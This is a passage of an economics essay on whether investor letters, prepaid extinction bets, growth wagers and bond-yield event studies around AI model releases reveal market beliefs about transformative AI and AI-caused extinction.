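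Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*, reports results from a letter dated 24 November. The fund lost 67 percent in July and 65 percent over the third quarter, but was up 88.5 percent for the year through September. A client who invested $100 on 1 January therefore had $539 at the end of June and about $189 at the end of September. A client who invested $100 at the end of June had $35 by the end of September.

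The fund's later results are less clear. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that on 30 September the fund held more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian cloud company, and call options on several other AI-related companies. SharonAI's shares fell 58 percent in October, but the fund's filing does not show whether it still owned them. Beren (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*, cautions that the cut may not mean a retreat from AI. Such filings leave out short positions and private investments, such as the fund's stake in Anthropic, which was worth an estimated $5 billion according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

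In the November letter, Aschenbrenner forecast superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, for 2028. He was betting on Anthropic and robots, and expected Nvidia, gold and property to lose value. He had stopped borrowing and suspended short selling, though he expected to resume it one day and perhaps to borrow again at lower levels.

The July losses do not refute his forecast, since he could be right about 2028 and still be unable to give his banks more collateral in July 2026. The earlier gains do not support a forecast of extinction either, because AI shares should do well as AI becomes more capable, whether or not it later kills people. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an observer sees a 50 percent chance that AI will become extremely capable and, if it does, a 10 percent chance that it will kill everyone. The overall risk is then 5 percent. If a boom in AI shares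 persuades the observer that extreme capability is 80 percent likely, the overall risk rises to 8 percent. The boom gives no reason to change the 10 percent figure, which is what believers and optimists mostly disagree about.

### Private bets on extinction

Two people can bet directly on extinction if the doubter pays first, because the believer can then enjoy the money even if he is right. Caplan (2017) published the terms of such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world does not count as ended if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface.

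Doubling money in about 13 years requires a real return of 5.5 percent a year. Caplan described the bet as mainly a prediction that real interest rates would stay below that level. The economist Scott Sumner commented that, apart from the publicity, "it's really just a loan". If Yudkowsky could have borrowed elsewhere at a real rate of 1 percent, accepting made financial sense only if he put the chance of extinction by 2030 at about 43 percent or more. If his alternative was a credit card charging 15 percent, the bet was a cheaper way to borrow, whatever he believed about extinction.

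Yudkowsky warned against inferring much from the bet. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a Go match and one on the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky said he wanted to exploit Caplan's winning streak by having him bet on the world's survival.

Nobody else took the same terms until 2026, when Greg Colburn accepted $250 in return for a promise to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). The bet runs for less than four years, so the implied real rate is above 19 percent a year. Caplan added that he had never met a believer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, as he thinks they would if they took their view seriously. But both bets make sense mainly for people who see a close to even chance of extinction by 2030, so someone who puts the chance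 at 10 percent can be very worried and still refuse.

Simon Lermen made a practical objection in 2026 that the believer would have only a short and mostly useless period to spend the money if the world did end, and that the sceptic has no reason to expect the believer to have saved enough to repay if it didn't. A cautious believer could set aside the original payment plus enough to cover the doubled repayment, but this would lock up twice the sum until the world ended and leave the believer with nothing extra to spend.

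Borrowers usually repay from later income, so the objection is weak for a debt of $200. It is much stronger for $200,000, because the sceptic would want collateral, which the believer would have to leave untouched. This limits prepaid bets to small sums or to people who trust each other.

Lermen proposed that believers bet instead on policies that would make survival more likely, such as a US moratorium on data centres. If the policy passes, the winner has a better chance of living to spend the money. But the odds would mostly reflect beliefs about politics, and anyone who bets against the moratorium gains a reason to oppose it.

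Some believers avoid the problem by betting on economic change. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan promises to pay Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, $5,000 if AI dramatically changes the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a larger wager from August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, US real output per person rises within a year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. A rebound from a recession would not be enough, because growth is measured from that peak. The parties deposited no money and rely on one another's reputations.

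These odds of 4 to 1 imply a 20 percent chance of explosive growth. But if such growth halved the value of an extra dollar to the people betting on it, the bet would be worth taking only if they thought growth was at least 33 percent likely. That discount may not apply to MacAskill, whose winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks. If everyone dies before either side wins, nobody pays, so the odds reflect beliefs about growth only in futures where people survive to settle the bet.

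## What bond prices show about investors' beliefs

The wager on explosive growth records the opinions of five people. Bond yields are a better guide to what the market as a whole believes, because they come from the trades of a great many investors with trillions of dollars at stake. The 30-year TIPS yield was about 1.6 percent when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked at it, and had risen to close to 3 percent by August 2026.

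### The rise in yields since 2022

The Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026) gives a 30-year TIPS yield of 2.96 percent for 4 August. On 20 August the Treasury sold 30-year TIPS at 2.973 percent, the highest yield at any such sale since October 2001 (Enna, 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*).

An investor who shorted long-term TIPS at a yield of 1.6 percent and held until the August sale gained roughly a quarter of the bonds' original value, before costs. The costs are large, because a short seller owes the bond's lender both the interest and the adjustments for inflation. The bond sold in August had first sold in February at a yield of 2.473 percent and a price of $97.93 per $100 of principal, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2026). In August it sold for $88.32, almost 10 percent less. But inflation had raised the principal by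 about 3 percent, so buying the bond back cost about $91, and the short seller gained only 7 percent. An interest payment of about $1.20 reduced that gain further, though the cash from the original sale would have earned some interest too. A short seller also pays a fee to borrow the security. One investor who considered shorting a fund of long-term TIPS found that the fee ranged from 4 to 6.44 percent a year, which over three and a half years would use up more than half of the gain from shorting at 1.6 percent.

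If AI had caused the entire rise of 1.4 points, the model that Chow and colleagues used in 2023 would imply a little more than a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043. The yield's history makes it hard to believe that AI caused the entire rise. Monthly averages in FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* show the yield climbing from -0.44 percent in November 2021 to 1.60 percent in November 2022, as the Federal Reserve raised short-term rates to fight inflation. ChatGPT came out on the last day of that period, so the yield rose more in the year before ChatGPT than in the nearly four years after it. The average was 2.48 percent in October 2023 and 2.41 percent in October 2025, although AI improved a great deal between those dates. And in October 2001, when hardly any investor was thinking about transformative AI, the Treasury sold 30-year TIPS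 at 3.465 percent.

People who follow the bond market have other explanations for the recent rise. Enna attributes it mostly to the inflation caused by the war in Iran and to heavier borrowing by governments and companies. Long-term yields in Japan and Germany also reached their highest levels in decades that August. Reuters' *Bond markets from U.S. to Japan whacked as inflation and fiscal worries* (2026) and the World Economic Forum's *Bond sell-off* (2026) give similar reasons. A government that borrows more has to offer higher yields to find buyers. Inflation affects TIPS less directly, since their payments rise with it. But investors who expect the central bank to keep short-term rates high until inflation falls will want a higher real return on long-term bonds too.

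Official policy can also push yields down. The day before the August sale, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the government would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds, and 30-year yields briefly fell by about 9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). But on 24 September the yield on ordinary 30-year Treasury bonds reached its highest level since 2004. In *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher*, Phillips (2026) links the rise to renewed fear of inflation and a strong report on the economy.

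AI may have contributed to some of this, since loans for data centres are part of the corporate borrowing and AI may be one reason the economy was strong. But the level of yields doesn't show how much AI contributed, so a believer who made money on the short had little evidence of having been right about AI.

### Yields around the release of new models

Andrews and Farboodi try to isolate the effect of AI by looking at the weeks around major model releases. In the July 2026 version of their paper, they use 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a flagship model. If investors think AI could change the whole economy, news about it should affect even the price of government bonds, which have no direct connection to the AI industry.

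Yields fell around these dates. At some maturities, they were on average more than 10 basis points lower after a release than 30 trading days before it, and they stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi point out that outside experts sometimes get early access to new models. The testing organisation METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. Such access is a fairly weak explanation for a fall in Treasury yields that began two or three weeks before the release.

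A release can also disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, to separate the good news from the bad. The median forecast for when the first general AI system will appear moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier.

Bond yields move every day for many reasons, so a fall around 30 release dates could be luck. Andrews and Farboodi check this with a permutation test. They pick 30 random trading days, matching the number of real releases in each calendar year, and measure how yields changed around them. They repeat this 5,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of random sets with a yield change at least as extreme as the real one, in either direction. A low p-value means luck is an unlikely explanation.

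Testing bonds of many maturities creates another problem, since one of them may look unusual by chance. The corrected p-values allow for this by comparing the most extreme change at any maturity in the real data with the most extreme change in each random set:

| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| The 17 around which forecasts moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 |
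| The 13 around which forecasts moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 |

The result for all 30 releases is significant at the usual 0.05 level in the shorter window but not in the longer one. Andrews and Farboodi explain that a reader who picks the better of the two windows should double its p-value. Doubling gives 0.078 for all 30 releases and 0.014 for the 17 that were good news, so the evidence for a fall around good news is much stronger than the evidence for a fall around releases in general.

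The permutation test assumes that release dates are as good as random within each year, but companies often respond to one another, and three models came out within a week in November 2025. A second test keeps the real pattern of dates and shifts it backwards and forwards against the record of yields by up to 199 trading days. This test has to leave out releases after 7 July 2025. For those of the 17 good-news releases that remain, the corrected p-value is 0.030 in the shorter window and 0.120 in the longer one.

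No single date accounts for the result, although removing certain pairs or trios of dates makes it statistically insignificant. This matters because GPT-4 came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, when investors had an obvious reason to buy safe bonds. Neither the S&P 500 index of American shares nor Nvidia's share price moved much differently around the releases than around random dates, which is odd because AI news that moves the market for government debt ought to move Nvidia's shares too.

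The choice of models matters even more. Almost all the models in the original study were closed, meaning their makers did not release the underlying files. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added more open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, from companies such as Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Its sample has 24 closed and 23 open models. Long-term yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around the typical closed release but rose by roughly 10 around the typical open one. Across all 47, the change was about zero.

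Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, but Andrews and Farboodi's strongest result depends on that distinction. They report that adding Meta and DeepSeek, which both make open-weight models, leaves their results much the same. The rise in yields around open releases is the less certain half of Björkegren's finding, because in some of his tests it is hard to distinguish from the general trend. But open and closed models use similar technology, so if yields really respond to them in opposite ways, investors must be reacting to more than how capable AI has become.

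### Why yields might fall on good news

Under the Ramsey rule, evidence that AI is advancing faster than expected should raise real rates, whether investors look forward to a boom or fear extinction. Andrews and Farboodi found that real rates fell instead.

Taken literally, the rule implies that each release led investors to expect either slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or such abundance that money loses its value. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, for the average release, expected annual consumption growth would have to fall by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of risk.

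Both totals are hard to accept. Chow and colleagues assumed growth of only 1.8 percent without AI, so a loss of 1.47 points would leave about 0.3 percent. The yearly chance of an extreme outcome can fall by 2.93 points only if it was at least that high in November 2022, when the 30-year real yield was 1.6 percent. Investors' beliefs may have moved back between releases. Andrews and Farboodi themselves find the numbers surprisingly large and consider some of the model's assumptions implausible.

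Bond prices can also show that a smaller chance of extreme outcomes does not fully explain their rise. An ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS due on the same day would be equally worthless after extinction. If only the chance of extinction had changed, both prices would have risen by the same percentage. Long-term ordinary bonds rose more than TIPS, which suggests that investors also lowered their forecasts of inflation.

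Other explanations don't assume that everyone shares in the gains. In Caleb Maresca's 2026 model, whose abstract Marginal Revolution reprinted, AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi describe the mechanism, in which people who own shares and other risky assets collect the gains. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds own few such assets and expect their wages to lose value, so they save more, which drives bond prices up and yields down.

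The Ramsey rule still holds for these savers, but with the growth rate of their own consumption instead of the economy's. If they discount the future at 1 percent a year, σ is 1, and they expect to consume 1 percent less each year, the rule gives an interest rate of zero, however fast the economy grows. Maresca's model also predicts that the extra return investors earn for holding risky shares instead of safe assets rises from 6 to more than 20 percent. It predicts a small fall in bond yields at every maturity, which at least resembles what Andrews and Farboodi found.

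The economist Ricardo Caballero reaches a similar result by modelling how the rich save. As Andrews and Farboodi summarise his model, the capital gains from an AI boom go mostly to households that save a larger share of their wealth as they grow richer. Their demand for places to put the extra savings lowers interest rates, which supports high share prices and further investment in AI. This savings-glut explanation, unlike Maresca's, does not require anyone to expect to become poorer.

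Björkegren's result offers both models some support. A closed AI model may concentrate profits in a few companies, while an open one spreads the benefits, so it would make sense for yields to fall after a closed release and rise after an open one. He mentions this as one of several possibilities. But if good news about AI affects yields by making shareholders richer, it should also raise share prices, and Nvidia and the S&P 500 barely reacted. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately owned throughout the period, so some of the gains may not have appeared in share prices.

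The interest rates these models predict depend heavily on their assumptions. In an earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) also assumes that AI will take over human labour, but there the income from that labour goes to households in proportion to the wealth they own when AI arrives. Households therefore compete to accumulate wealth beforehand. The one-year interest rate is 9.85 percent with Cotra's timelines and 16.34 percent with the shorter timelines from Metaculus. Without this competition, both rates are about 3 percent.

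More saving would normally lower interest rates. In this model it doesn't, because only capital such as factories and machines gives its owner a claim on AI labour. A household that lends money gives up the chance to buy capital with it, so it demands a high interest rate. Households save to get a larger claim than others, but they all start out equal and save equally hard, so none of them succeeds. At the start they save about 80 percent of the economy's output, which Maresca concedes is extreme. Two models in which AI takes workers' income therefore predict opposite effects on interest rates, depending on who can buy the assets that will profit from AI.

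Treasury bonds may also have become safer. In the essay *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and the economist Hanno Lustig note that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. They cite official estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the US government would lose $572 billion in revenue, while its mandatory spending, on programmes such as Social Security and Medicare, would fall by only $43 billion. The reverse holds when growth speeds up. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would make the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more and, if investors took full account of it, lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 70 basis points.

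This account is attractive partly because it needs only a small change in beliefs. On the same scale, yields could fall by 10 basis points if investors raised their growth forecasts by less than 0.02 points. The account also allows the truly risk-free rate to rise, as it should under the Ramsey rule, while Treasury yields fall because bondholders demand less compensation for risk. Its authors note that Congress might give the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003.

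Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of this in the price of insurance against a default by the US government, but the price mostly did not change around the releases. Bondholders can also lose money through inflation without any default, so this evidence counts against only part of the explanation. But yields also fell on TIPS, which protect their owners from inflation.

Growth might also consist of new goods, such as the life-extending medicine in Trammell's example, that would keep an extra dollar valuable to people who have become richer. This easily explains why yields might not rise. For yields to fall, investors would have to expect new goods that would make a future dollar worth more to them than they had previously thought, despite their greater wealth.

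None of these explanations accounts for why yields did not clearly rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that even those releases were mildly good news. On another Metaculus question, forecasters' probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around the 13 disappointing releases and by 1.3 points around the other 17. Most of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, because the probability was soon above 95 percent and had little room to rise.

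### From low rates to long timelines

Chow and colleagues' 2023 inference holds only if real rates rise when investors come to expect transformative AI. The event studies give some reason to think that investors take AI seriously, but they leave in doubt even whether that expectation raises or lowers rates. If Maresca's 2026 model is right, safe yields would be low even if investors were confident of 11 percent growth. Low yields are therefore weak evidence against a boom whose gains go mainly to the owners of capital. They are better evidence against a widely shared boom with 30 percent growth, since ordinary savers would then expect to be much richer too.

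The inference is also stronger for extinction. Wealth shifts, savings gluts and sounder public finances all affect how much people want to save for a future in which they are alive. A saver who sees a 10 percent chance of dying with everyone else within the year still demands a high return, and it is hard to see how any of these factors could offset that. Real yields near 3 percent suggest that most investors see no such risk. They may have considered and dismissed it. Or they may never have considered it, which is what critics who doubt that anyone can profit from pricing extinction would expect.
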